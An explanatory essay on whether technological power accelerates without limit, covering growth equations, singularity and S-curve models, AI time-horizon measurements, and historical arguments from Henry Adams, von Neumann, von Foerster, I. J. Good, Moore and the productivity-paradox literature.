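# Does technological power accelerate without limit, and what does AI change?

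## What accelerating without limit would mean

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology improves at a rising speed because each improvement helps people make the next. Historians, physicists, economists and computer scientists have proposed versions of it since the early twentieth century. In the boldest version, computers, the internet and now artificial intelligence (AI) each strengthen this feedback loop, and nothing in principle stops it. Critics doubt that progress is still speeding up, or expect it to reach physical, economic or intellectual limits.

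The bold version of the claim has three steps. Technology raises capability, meaning how much people and their machines can do. Greater capability then speeds up the development of technology, as when engineers use today's computers to design the next generation of chips, or when a richer society pays for more researchers. Finally, no part of this loop has a known end. The first two steps describe a mechanism that anyone can observe. The third is a claim that nobody has found a limit, so it needs a different kind of support. Someone can accept that the loop exists but deny that it accelerates, or accept that it accelerates but still expect it to reach a limit.

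### The growth equation

Let A stand for capability on some numerical scale, and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI that helps to build better AI, starts from the equation that economists commonly use for such feedback:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When A doubles, the yearly gain is multiplied by 2^p. If p is 0, there is no feedback and A grows by the same amount each year. If p is between 0 and 1, the yearly gain keeps growing but the percentage growth rate falls. If p is 1, the percentage rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A grows.

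Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.03, so that growth begins at 3% a year whatever the exponent.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 66 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

With p at 1.5, A becomes infinite after about 67 years because each doubling takes only about 71% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one. With p at 1, every doubling takes 23 years, so A keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

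A feedback loop is therefore not enough for acceleration in the strong sense. With p at 0.5, technology does speed up the making of technology, and each year's gain is larger than the last, but the percentage growth rate falls forever. People who say that progress "accelerates" sometimes mean that the yearly gain is growing and sometimes that the percentage rate is, and the percentage rate grows only if p is above 1. Even with p at 0.5, A has no ceiling and will pass any level given enough time.

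The equation's long-run behaviour also changes abruptly when the exponent p passes 1. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. In the equation this is eventually true, but it can take a very long time. With p at 1.01, A becomes infinite after some 3,300 years. After 60 years it would be 6.15, compared with 5.95 if p were 0.99. Sixty years of data with an error of a few percent would therefore not be enough to distinguish a path that ends in a singularity from one whose percentage growth keeps slowing. Ord raises the same problem for AI, where measurements are rough and long-run behaviour near the border depends on very small differences.

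Whether A accelerates also depends on what it measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating of players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as Ord points out, so the same programs have improved exponentially on the underlying scale of odds. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raises this as a "quibble" against forecasts of runaway machine intelligence. It is a more serious problem for the claim that intelligence, as opposed to transistors or output, is growing exponentially, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

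### Mathematical and technological singularities

Mathematicians call the point at which a formula gives an infinite value a singularity. Walsh's example is 1/(1 − t), which blows up when t reaches 1, whereas 2^t grows fast and stays finite at every date. Growth of the kind in the last column of the table is hyperbolic, the best-known route to such a finite-time singularity. (It isn't the only way to outrun an exponential: some equations outside this family grow faster than any exponential and never reach infinity at a date.)

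Writers on technology borrowed the word and use it more loosely. In their sense, a technological singularity is a forecast that technical change will become too fast for people to foresee or follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the forecasters into three schools, according to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Ray Kurzweil's school extrapolates exponential trends in information technology. Vernor Vinge's school stresses an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer can see nothing. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) applies this image to the arrival of minds more capable than human ones. The third school follows the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". None of these forecasts requires any quantity to become infinite. Exponential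 growth would be enough if it outpaced human understanding.

Researchers who fit equations that reach infinity at a finite date mostly read that date as a warning that the equation will fail. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette extrapolated past growth of population and output to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They took it to signal an abrupt change to a new regime, and noted that population growth had already peaked in 1970. Physicists also treat a singularity as a sign of where a theory stops applying.

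An infinite value can even be harmless. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs between failures. If the system's reliability rises to 100%, that time goes to infinity, but this only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

### S-curves

Most exponential growth eventually stops, and the usual model of how it stops is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. While A is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is very close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, that term falls toward zero, and so does growth. The result is an S-curve that is steepest when A is half of K.

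If the exponential case from the table had a ceiling of 100, A would be 5.8 after 60 years instead of 6.0. With a ceiling of 1,000, the two paths would differ by about half a percent, and with a ceiling of a million, no real measurement could detect the difference. The percentage growth rate falls gradually as A approaches the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, it has halved by the time A is halfway there, after 153 years, and someone with very clean data could notice that. But until that midpoint each year's gain is larger than the last, so progress would still seem to be speeding up to the people living through it. An accelerating record is therefore not enough to tell whether there is a ceiling.

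A current dispute about AI shows how hard this is in practice. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a system completes half the time. The horizon has risen exponentially since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, concedes that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar and that, without signs of levelling off, predicting a plateau is "essentially impossible". *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's figures and puts its midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past. It does not claim to refute the exponential, and says that data alone cannot rule out either curve. The forum post *METR's data can't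 distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes of growth, one of them with a ceiling, and all four match the record about equally well. On one accelerating path, AI systems reach month-long tasks in late 2027; on the exponential path, they do so in autumn 2028; on the path with a ceiling, they almost never do. The post also tries a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the data barely move the estimated date from where the starting assumptions put it.

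Later figures count against the early midpoint. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's series up to Claude Mythos, added in May 2026, and still found an exponential rise. If the curve had passed its midpoint eleven months earlier, growth should have been slowing by then. This isn't evidence against a later midpoint, and the measure is nearing its limit. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

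A good reply to the S-curve argument is that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so the total keeps climbing. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this. They multiply several S-curves with staggered midpoints and show that the product grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint, then flattens. In their account of AI, basic language models supplied the first wave and training in step-by-step reasoning the second. So even if every individual technology saturates, it doesn't follow that technology as a whole does. Continued growth depends on new curves arriving, which past successions don't guarantee and a fit to the old curves can't be used to predict.

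### Four meanings of "no clear limit"

Taken literally, growth without limit could mean that A reaches infinity by some date. This requires an exponent that stays above 1 at every level of A. If A counts something physical, any finite stock of energy or matter would break that condition. A minimum time for each trip round the loop would also break it, which matters a great deal for AI.

A weaker claim is that growth continues forever, with no date attached. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, Trammell and Korinek distinguish between a permanently higher growth rate, a growth rate that rises without bound, and infinite output in finite time. The first two never produce an infinite value at any date, but they do require that output never reach a limit. Endless improvement also doesn't guarantee unlimited growth. Walsh notes that if each generation of machines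 improves by half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds a doubling, even over infinitely many generations.

Whether a ceiling is too far off to matter in practice depends on how fast growth is as well as how high the ceiling is. A quantity growing at 3% a year would take about 460 years to reach a ceiling a million times above its present level. If it doubled every 4.3 months, the pace that the forum post estimates for METR's time horizon, it would take about seven years. In the worked example with p at 1.5, raising the ceiling from 100 to a million delays reaching it by less than seven years.

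Finally, "no clear limit" may mean that a limit exists but nobody can locate it. This reading is the easiest to defend, because the arithmetic of an S-curve makes its ceiling almost impossible to locate from the early slope. It is also compatible with reaching the limit next year. People who argue for unlimited progress often start from not knowing where the limit is and end up treating it as remote, a claim that needs separate evidence about physics, economics or the supply of ideas. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI at quite different heights, from the limits of reasoning itself down to those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data, and the lowest one that researchers cannot get around sets the actual limit.

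Most proponents hold that the limit is very distant or that nobody can locate it. No survey confirms this, but the leading proponents are fairly explicit. Ord is unsure whether anyone working on these models believes that the infinite value will occur, and *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), a catalogue of the meanings of "singularity", says that few people, if any, expect infinite progress in finite time. Ord recounts that Kurzweil found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come out of "a finite world". Muehlhauser (2012) argued for an intelligence explosion but explicitly declined to assume that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped. Proving that infinite progress is impossible therefore leaves most of the proponents' position intact, and a critic who wants to weaken it has to show that some limit is near.

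### Why this is a question about catastrophic risk

Technological power includes the power to destroy. If the two grow together, mistakes and attacks can do more harm, and there is less time to notice and respond. In the worked example with p at 1.5, the fifth doubling takes 4.9 years. From then on, a government that needs five years to agree on a rule and enforce it would be regulating a world that had more than doubled in power since drafting began. Ord similarly worries that AI that speeds up AI research may accelerate the work that creates dangers more than the safety research and public deliberation that contain them. He also worries that larger jumps between systems would leave fewer chances to learn from moderately dangerous ones. These problems don't depend on power becoming infinite, or even on an exponent above 1. Ord observes that a tenfold speed-up alone would pack a decade of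 progress into each year.

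## 1909 to 1965: The first formulas for acceleration

### Henry Adams and the law of squares

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the first attempts to measure how fast technology accelerates. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, he used coal as his measure of capability. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. Part of this rise came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840. The tonnage of coal would then have grown 16- to 21-fold.

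Adams thought the ocean steamer was the easiest case to measure. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower, and by halving that figure every ten years he calculated 234 horsepower for 1835. He called this accurate enough but didn't compare it with the engine of any real ship of 1835, so the calculation illustrates the rate of doubling more than it tests it.

A steady ten-year doubling is exponential growth, but Adams believed that the doubling time had shrunk over the centuries. For the eighteenth century he was willing to assume 25 or 50 years, and before 1400 he thought progress too slight to measure. He had no data for these earlier rates, and wrote that the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. As a general law he proposed that each century's force is the square of the previous century's. A force of 10 would become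 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Adams chose the formula because it was simple, and conceded that any other would do as well.

He also described a feedback loop in which new sources of power attracted more people to search for others. He had seen the number of searchers grow from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, and their instruments had become far better. He predicted that if the rate held, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that bombs would double in force and number every ten years.

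Adams later turned the squares into a timetable. He dated his essay on the "rule of phase" 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams took the idea from physical chemistry, where the American scientist Willard Gibbs had worked out how substances pass between solid, liquid and gas. He supposed that human thought also changes phase abruptly, as water turns to steam. He assumed that each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years.

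| Phase of thought | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

By this calculation, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the same arithmetic put the limit at about 2025. Adams left open what would follow. It might be a very long stationary period, of the kind John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from worm to butterfly.

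The square root of a length of time depends on the unit, so better data couldn't have fixed this calculation. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years instead of 17. If Adams had counted in months, the ethereal phase would have ended in 1905, before he wrote the essay. He also reached a final date only because he stopped after the fourth phase. Under his rule, the next phases would last about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, and they would continue forever, each closer to one year long. His coal figures are better evidence, but they show sixty years of roughly exponential growth and no approaching limit.

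### Von Neumann and an Earth of fixed size

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) wrote that technology was still accelerating, more than thirty years after Adams's first end date. Von Neumann had helped design early electronic computers and sat on the United States Atomic Energy Commission. According to The Free Press, he wrote the essay for *Fortune*, which had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980.

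He described a mechanism but gave no formula. The industrial revolution had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster, and each of these made the other two more effective. But faster technology had mostly not shortened how long things took, because human reaction times and habits set most time scales. People had instead used the extra speed to run larger operations in the same time, so companies, armies and states grew. As long as there was more of the Earth to expand into, this growth absorbed the tensions that technology created.

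By 1955 the room for technology to expand geographically was running out. Von Neumann thought that even the larger countries of western continental Europe had been too small as military units by 1940, and that nuclear weapons had since made every country vulnerable. A minor invention in nuclear weaponry might now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He therefore saw the Earth's size as a limit on the safety margin that had made technological progress tolerable, "not on technological progress as such". He expected technology to keep accelerating after that margin had gone.

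He also doubted that anyone could hold back the dangerous parts of technology. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that any attempt to separate them would fail within about a decade, and that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. A ban would have to cover the whole world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary. He did not think industrial societies would accept such restraint before the disasters they feared had happened. "For progress there is no cure," von Neumann concluded. He thought only relative safety was possible, and that it would depend on a long series of small, correct decisions.

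Von Neumann's specific forecasts have a mixed record. He thought energy might be as free as air within a few decades and that people would probably intervene in the climate on a vast scale, but neither happened. He did better on carbon dioxide, suggesting that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He also warned that most first guesses about the social effects of technology are wrong, which applies to his pessimism too. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann*, a 1958 obituary, that von Neumann had thought another calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War.

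The same obituary contains the earliest well-known use of the word "singularity" for the future of technology. Ulam mentions a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of ...", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. This is Ulam's one-sentence summary of a talk between friends, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's prediction. Ulam gives no date or argument and doesn't record who said what. The phrase "gives the appearance" is also weaker than a forecast.

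To a mathematician, "essential singularity" has a narrower meaning than "singularity". Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of simply growing towards infinity. If Ulam and von Neumann meant the term technically, it would describe a future that nobody can extrapolate, but they may have meant it loosely. Just before this passage, Ulam reports that von Neumann also worried that people might lose interest in science altogether, in which case progress would end.

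### The population formula of 1960

Neither Adams nor von Neumann had an equation they could fit to a long record. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot, found one for world population. *Doomsday*, their article in *Science*, forecasts in its subtitle that population will approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it keeps growing as it has for two thousand years.

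Von Foerster and colleagues started from the simplest model of a population N, in which births and deaths are fixed proportions of N. This gives dN/dt = aN, which is exponential growth. In many species, crowding then slows growth because individuals compete for food. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population is better at overcoming hazards and improving its living conditions. The researchers therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people, in effect treating population as both the product and the source of technology.

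To estimate how strongly it rises, they took 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958 from the literature, according to the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The number 2026.87 is the date at which the denominator reaches zero, and 87% of the way through 2026 falls in mid-November. One year before that date the denominator is 1, so the constant at the top, 179 billion, is the population that the formula gives for November 2025. The power of 0.99 is so close to 1 that population doubles roughly whenever the remaining time halves. Starting from the year 1, the first doubling takes about 1,000 years, the next 500 and the one after that 250. In the terms of the general growth equation, dN/dt is proportional to N^2.01, which is an exponent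 p of about 2. Doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate and quadruples the number of people it adds each year.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual, rounded from United Nations figures (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| early October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

Five weeks before its predicted date, the forecast is clearly wrong, but it looked right for a surprisingly long time. Umpleby, a management scholar who followed the debate, lists later articles that include one from 1975 asking whether doomsday was on target and his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted date.

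By then the growth rate had been falling for about a quarter of a century. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year. In the formula, the growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left, so it was only 1.5% in 1960 and didn't reach 2% until 1977. Real growth was faster than this in the 1960s, so the actual population moved ahead of the formula's. The formula's rate then rose to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020, while real growth fell below 2% by 1990 and to about 1% by 2020. The actual population stayed ahead until the mid-1990s, so anyone who compared only the totals would have missed that the acceleration had stopped around 1970, which was visible much earlier in the growth rate.

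The formula stopped fitting the data because the link from better technology to more people weakened. For most of history, better technology meant that more children survived, and more people then produced more technology. In the twentieth century technology kept improving, but families had fewer children as they grew richer. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that progress then produced new researchers more slowly. After the formula was published, the economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller economic explanation of the older population record. The formula would have failed anyway, because growth that depends on human births has a minimum generation time. From May 2025, the formula requires the population to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

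Readers have disagreed about how seriously the authors meant it. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, a contemporary report, described von Foerster's equations as earnest and scholarly. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), a blog post, says that he was joking but had a point, that if the doubling time keeps falling towards zero, some fundamental change has to come first. The authors' 1962 follow-up contrasted "projections" with "forecasts" in its title, which fits this reading, as does the "if" in the original subtitle. Read as a warning that the trend must break before November 2026, the article was correct. But such a warning is easy to satisfy, because the break could be a famine, a collapse or smaller families, and could come at any time in 66 years.

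### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good proposed a loop that doesn't depend on births. He had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, and he wrote at a time when computers were improving extremely fast. In a talk on atomic defence, von Neumann had estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold gain in ten years. Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), asks what would happen if such machines could do the thinking of their designers. His argument has four steps:

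1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defines as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

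Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he supported some steps of his argument much better than others.

Good's claim that people can build an ultraintelligent machine is a forecast. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells store memory and meaning. The theory was a proposal for research and could not show that the research would succeed. He also thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, an online collection of AI predictions, counts this prediction as a failure. The missed date is weak evidence against the rest of his argument, which doesn't depend on when the first machine arrives.

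It is hard to deny that design is an intellectual activity, but building a machine also requires people to obtain materials, run factories and carry out experiments. These take time however clever the designer is. If the physical work takes two years, the next generation of machines will take at least two years, even with perfect design.

The step to better machines has a less obvious gap. Good compares his machine with any single person, however clever, but a community of engineers and scientists would have spent many years building it. A machine could outperform each of them individually and still make slower progress than all of them together. A defender of Good can answer that people would run many fast copies of the machine. This is plausible, but it adds the assumption that the machines are cheap enough.

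The largest unproved assumption is in the repetition. The four steps leave open how much better each new machine is than the last and how long it takes to arrive. If the first machine takes a year to design a successor 50% more capable than itself, what happens next depends entirely on how large the later improvements are and how long each one takes.

| Later rounds | Capability after ten rounds | If the rounds continue |
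|---|---|---|
| Each adds 50% and takes a year | 58 times the first machine | Exponential growth |
| Each adds 50%, and more capable machines work proportionally faster | 58 times, in 2.9 years | Infinite value after three years |
| Each adds half the percentage of the one before and takes a year | 2.4 times | Never passes 2.4 times |

All three cases satisfy Good's premises, since every machine designs a better one, but only the first two look like an explosion. An explosion requires each round to yield about as much as the last, or at least that the yield not shrink too quickly, and Good asserts this without proof. One reason to doubt it is that designers usually find the easy improvements first, so a better machine also faces harder problems. Good could reply that the better machine is more able to solve them. His argument doesn't establish which effect is stronger, and researchers have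 only recently tried to measure this.

Part of Good's conclusion holds even if the gains shrink, because he defined the first machine as far more intelligent than any human. Repeated improvement affects how much wider the gap grows and how quickly. A single machine that never designed a successor would therefore still raise the question of control. Good knew this and made his claim about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He gave no argument that it would be, although he opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

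Good's loop would also remove two constraints in the earlier theories. Von Neumann had treated human reaction times as fixed, so that faster technology mostly increased the scale of what people did. Machines that design machines could also shorten the time it took. Von Foerster's loop had stalled because richer societies stopped turning wealth into larger families. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the link by turning money directly into researchers. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a copy of a working program is ready as soon as there is a computer to run it on.

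## 1945 to the 2020s: What computers and the internet did for human capability

### Bush, Licklider and Engelbart

Good expected machines to take over design from people. Three American researchers of the same period proposed a loop in which computers would help human researchers think, and those researchers would then build better computers.

The first of them, Vannevar Bush, had directed the work of some 6,000 scientists during the Second World War. Bush (1945), in *As We May Think*, argued that the volume and specialisation of research were holding it back. Scientists published more than anyone could read, and each specialist knew less and less about neighbouring fields. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity had gone unused for a generation because his paper didn't reach the few people able to build on it. Microfilm that shrank pages a hundredfold in each direction would fit a million books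 into one end of a desk, but the main difficulty was finding the right item. Libraries file a document in one place under one heading, whereas human memory moves from one idea to another by association.

Bush proposed a desk he called the memex, with screens, a keyboard and a store of microfilm. Its owner could join any two documents permanently by tapping a key, build up long "trails" of linked documents, and copy a trail for a friend. Nobody built a memex, but links between web pages connect documents in a similar way. Bush was too cautious about hardware. He expected future calculating machines to be at least 100 times faster than those of 1945, and von Neumann estimated that computing capacity grew by much more than that within ten years.

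In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours to try to measure how much thinking time a computer could save. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements to a common scale, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was his own only subject, and he knew that this sample was inadequate.

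If Licklider's figure was right, a computer that did the preparation ten times faster would have let him work 4.3 times as fast. One that did it instantly would have let him work 6.7 times as fast, and no later computer could push the gain past that, because the remaining 15% of his work would still take as long as before. Taking over clerical work therefore raises the level of capability a great deal, but only once. Licklider did have reason to hope for more, because he noticed that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable. A faster machine would also let him take on problems he had been avoiding.

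Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, adding that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In his notes *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) takes Licklider to mean that computers helping people think may be a stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth planning for.

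Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, based a research plan on a feedback loop in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He advised researchers to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. They should start with tools for computer programmers, because the researchers would be writing many programs themselves. A group of four to six people would build tools that made them better at building tools. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan and thought the work "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

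Engelbart argued that dozens of disciplines could contribute improvements, that each improvement would set off others, and that progress would continue until all of those disciplines stalled. This supports continued improvement, but like Good's argument, it doesn't show that each round would yield as much as the last. Engelbart's most striking number comes from a fictional scene in which three people sharing linked computers solve problems perhaps ten times as effectively as three people without them. He proposed to test the idea by trying it, and to bring in more careful science if the group saw no obvious gains after about a year. In 1968 his laboratory demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared on-screen editing. This proved that the tools worked, but it couldn't show whether they had sped up the development of the next ones.

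### Moore's observation

Engelbart thought researchers could begin without waiting for faster computers, but the hardware soon improved far more than anything else in his plan. Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described the trend in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit, or chip, carries many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging over more of them but also makes a defect more likely, so at any time the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for this rate to change for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components by 1975.

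According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five data points, for the years from 1959 to 1964. Yet the forecast turned out well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the next ten years, which would make his figure too high by a factor of about two.

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel and wanted to know how long the doubling could last. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he split the growth since 1959 into three parts.

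| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5 |
| Better design of circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.6 |
| All three together | about 64,000 | 16 |

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and their lines finer. But design had contributed most, and was close to its limit. The newest memory chips had so little unused surface that cleverer layouts could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have given a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the pace might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

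This second forecast lasted much longer than the first. Our World in Data's *Moore's Law* finds that transistor counts doubled about every two years for more than half a century. Twenty-five such doublings multiply the count by 33 million. Moore denied ever giving the 18-month doubling time that people often quote, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company's pace had slipped to nearer two and a half years. Moore had anticipated this in the title of a 2003 paper, "No Exponential Is Forever: but 'Forever' Can Be Delayed!"

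The growth rate described by Moore's law more than halved in the 1970s, from 100% a year (doubling every year) to 41% (doubling every two years), and then stayed roughly constant for decades. In the growth equation, this looks like an exponent of about 1 at most. Yet forecasters often treat Moore's law as the model case of accelerating technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Kurzweil used it as a template for technology in general.

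There was still a feedback loop. Moore had suggested in 1965 that automated procedures might turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering, and engineers later designed chips on computers made from earlier chips. But chip makers also had to employ more and more researchers to keep up the pace. So in the technology where the loop is easiest to see, it helped sustain exponential growth for half a century but did not increase the growth rate.

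### The productivity paradox

Transistor counts are a poor guide to what people can do with computers. Economists have a broader measure, labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. If computers made people in general more capable, productivity should grow faster.

"You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote in the New York Times Book Review. He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters*, a book on industry by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Solow pointed out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, during what people felt to be a technological revolution. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox.

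| Period | Growth of US labour productivity per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.4% | 21 |
| 1979–1997 | 1.2% | 58 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 2005–2016 | 1.3% | 54 |

The first two rates come from *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, and the last two from *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2017). The two sources use different editions of the official data, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the large swings are not in doubt. Growth was fast after the war, slow while computers spread through offices, fast again for about a decade, and then slow while most people acquired smartphones. Total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital together and is closer to a measure of technology. Its growth also fell sharply,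 from 2.2% a year before the slowdown to 0.3% between 1979 and 1994, according to the Issues in Science and Technology article.

Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed economists' explanations. A simple one is that computers were not really everywhere, since they made up only a small share of the economy's equipment and buildings. According to Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, computers reached about 5% of the value of business equipment only in the late 1980s, double their share ten years earlier, so Solow was writing just as they became common. This explanation weakened with time. Bakos (1998), in *The Productivity Payoff of Computers*, cites some estimates that information technology accounted for 30% of new capital investment by 1998, when official productivity growth was still modest.

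Triplett also considered the possibility that there was no paradox, because people were counting innovations instead of measuring them as a percentage of existing products. An economy with 1,000 products that gains 30 new ones a year expands its range by 3%. Once it has 10,000 products, it needs 300 new ones a year to keep up that rate. If it gained only 150, people would see five times as many new products each year as their grandparents did, but the range would be growing half as fast. People may often be making the same mistake when they talk about accelerating change.

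The productivity boom that began around 1995 seemed to show that computers raised productivity, but it didn't last. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed in *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (2012) that productivity growth had slowed after the early to mid 2000s, before the financial crisis. In later work he found the slowdown in the industries that make information technology or use it heavily. This suggests that computers caused the boom and that their contribution then faded.

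DeLong (2014) read Fernald's numbers differently, with the recession as the turning point. In Fernald's series, potential output, meaning what the economy could produce at normal employment, grew by 3.2% a year from 2003 to 2007 and by 1.45% a year afterwards. But potential output also grows when more people work, so it can keep growing quickly while productivity growth is already falling. Fernald's dating is more convincing for productivity itself.

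### Why gains arrive late

The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the electric generator that Werner von Siemens invented in 1866. Electrification had a similar delay, taking decades to show up in productivity (Econlib, 2007). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

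Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used this history to explain how impressive technology and poor productivity growth can exist together. They compared four possible reasons: the technology may be disappointing, the statistics may miss its benefits, a few firms may capture the gains while others waste effort competing for them, or the gains may take time. They considered delay the most important. A technology with many uses raises productivity only after firms have invented new products, retrained their staff and reorganised their work, which costs far more than the machines. About half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, some thirty years after alternating-current systems had begun to spread.

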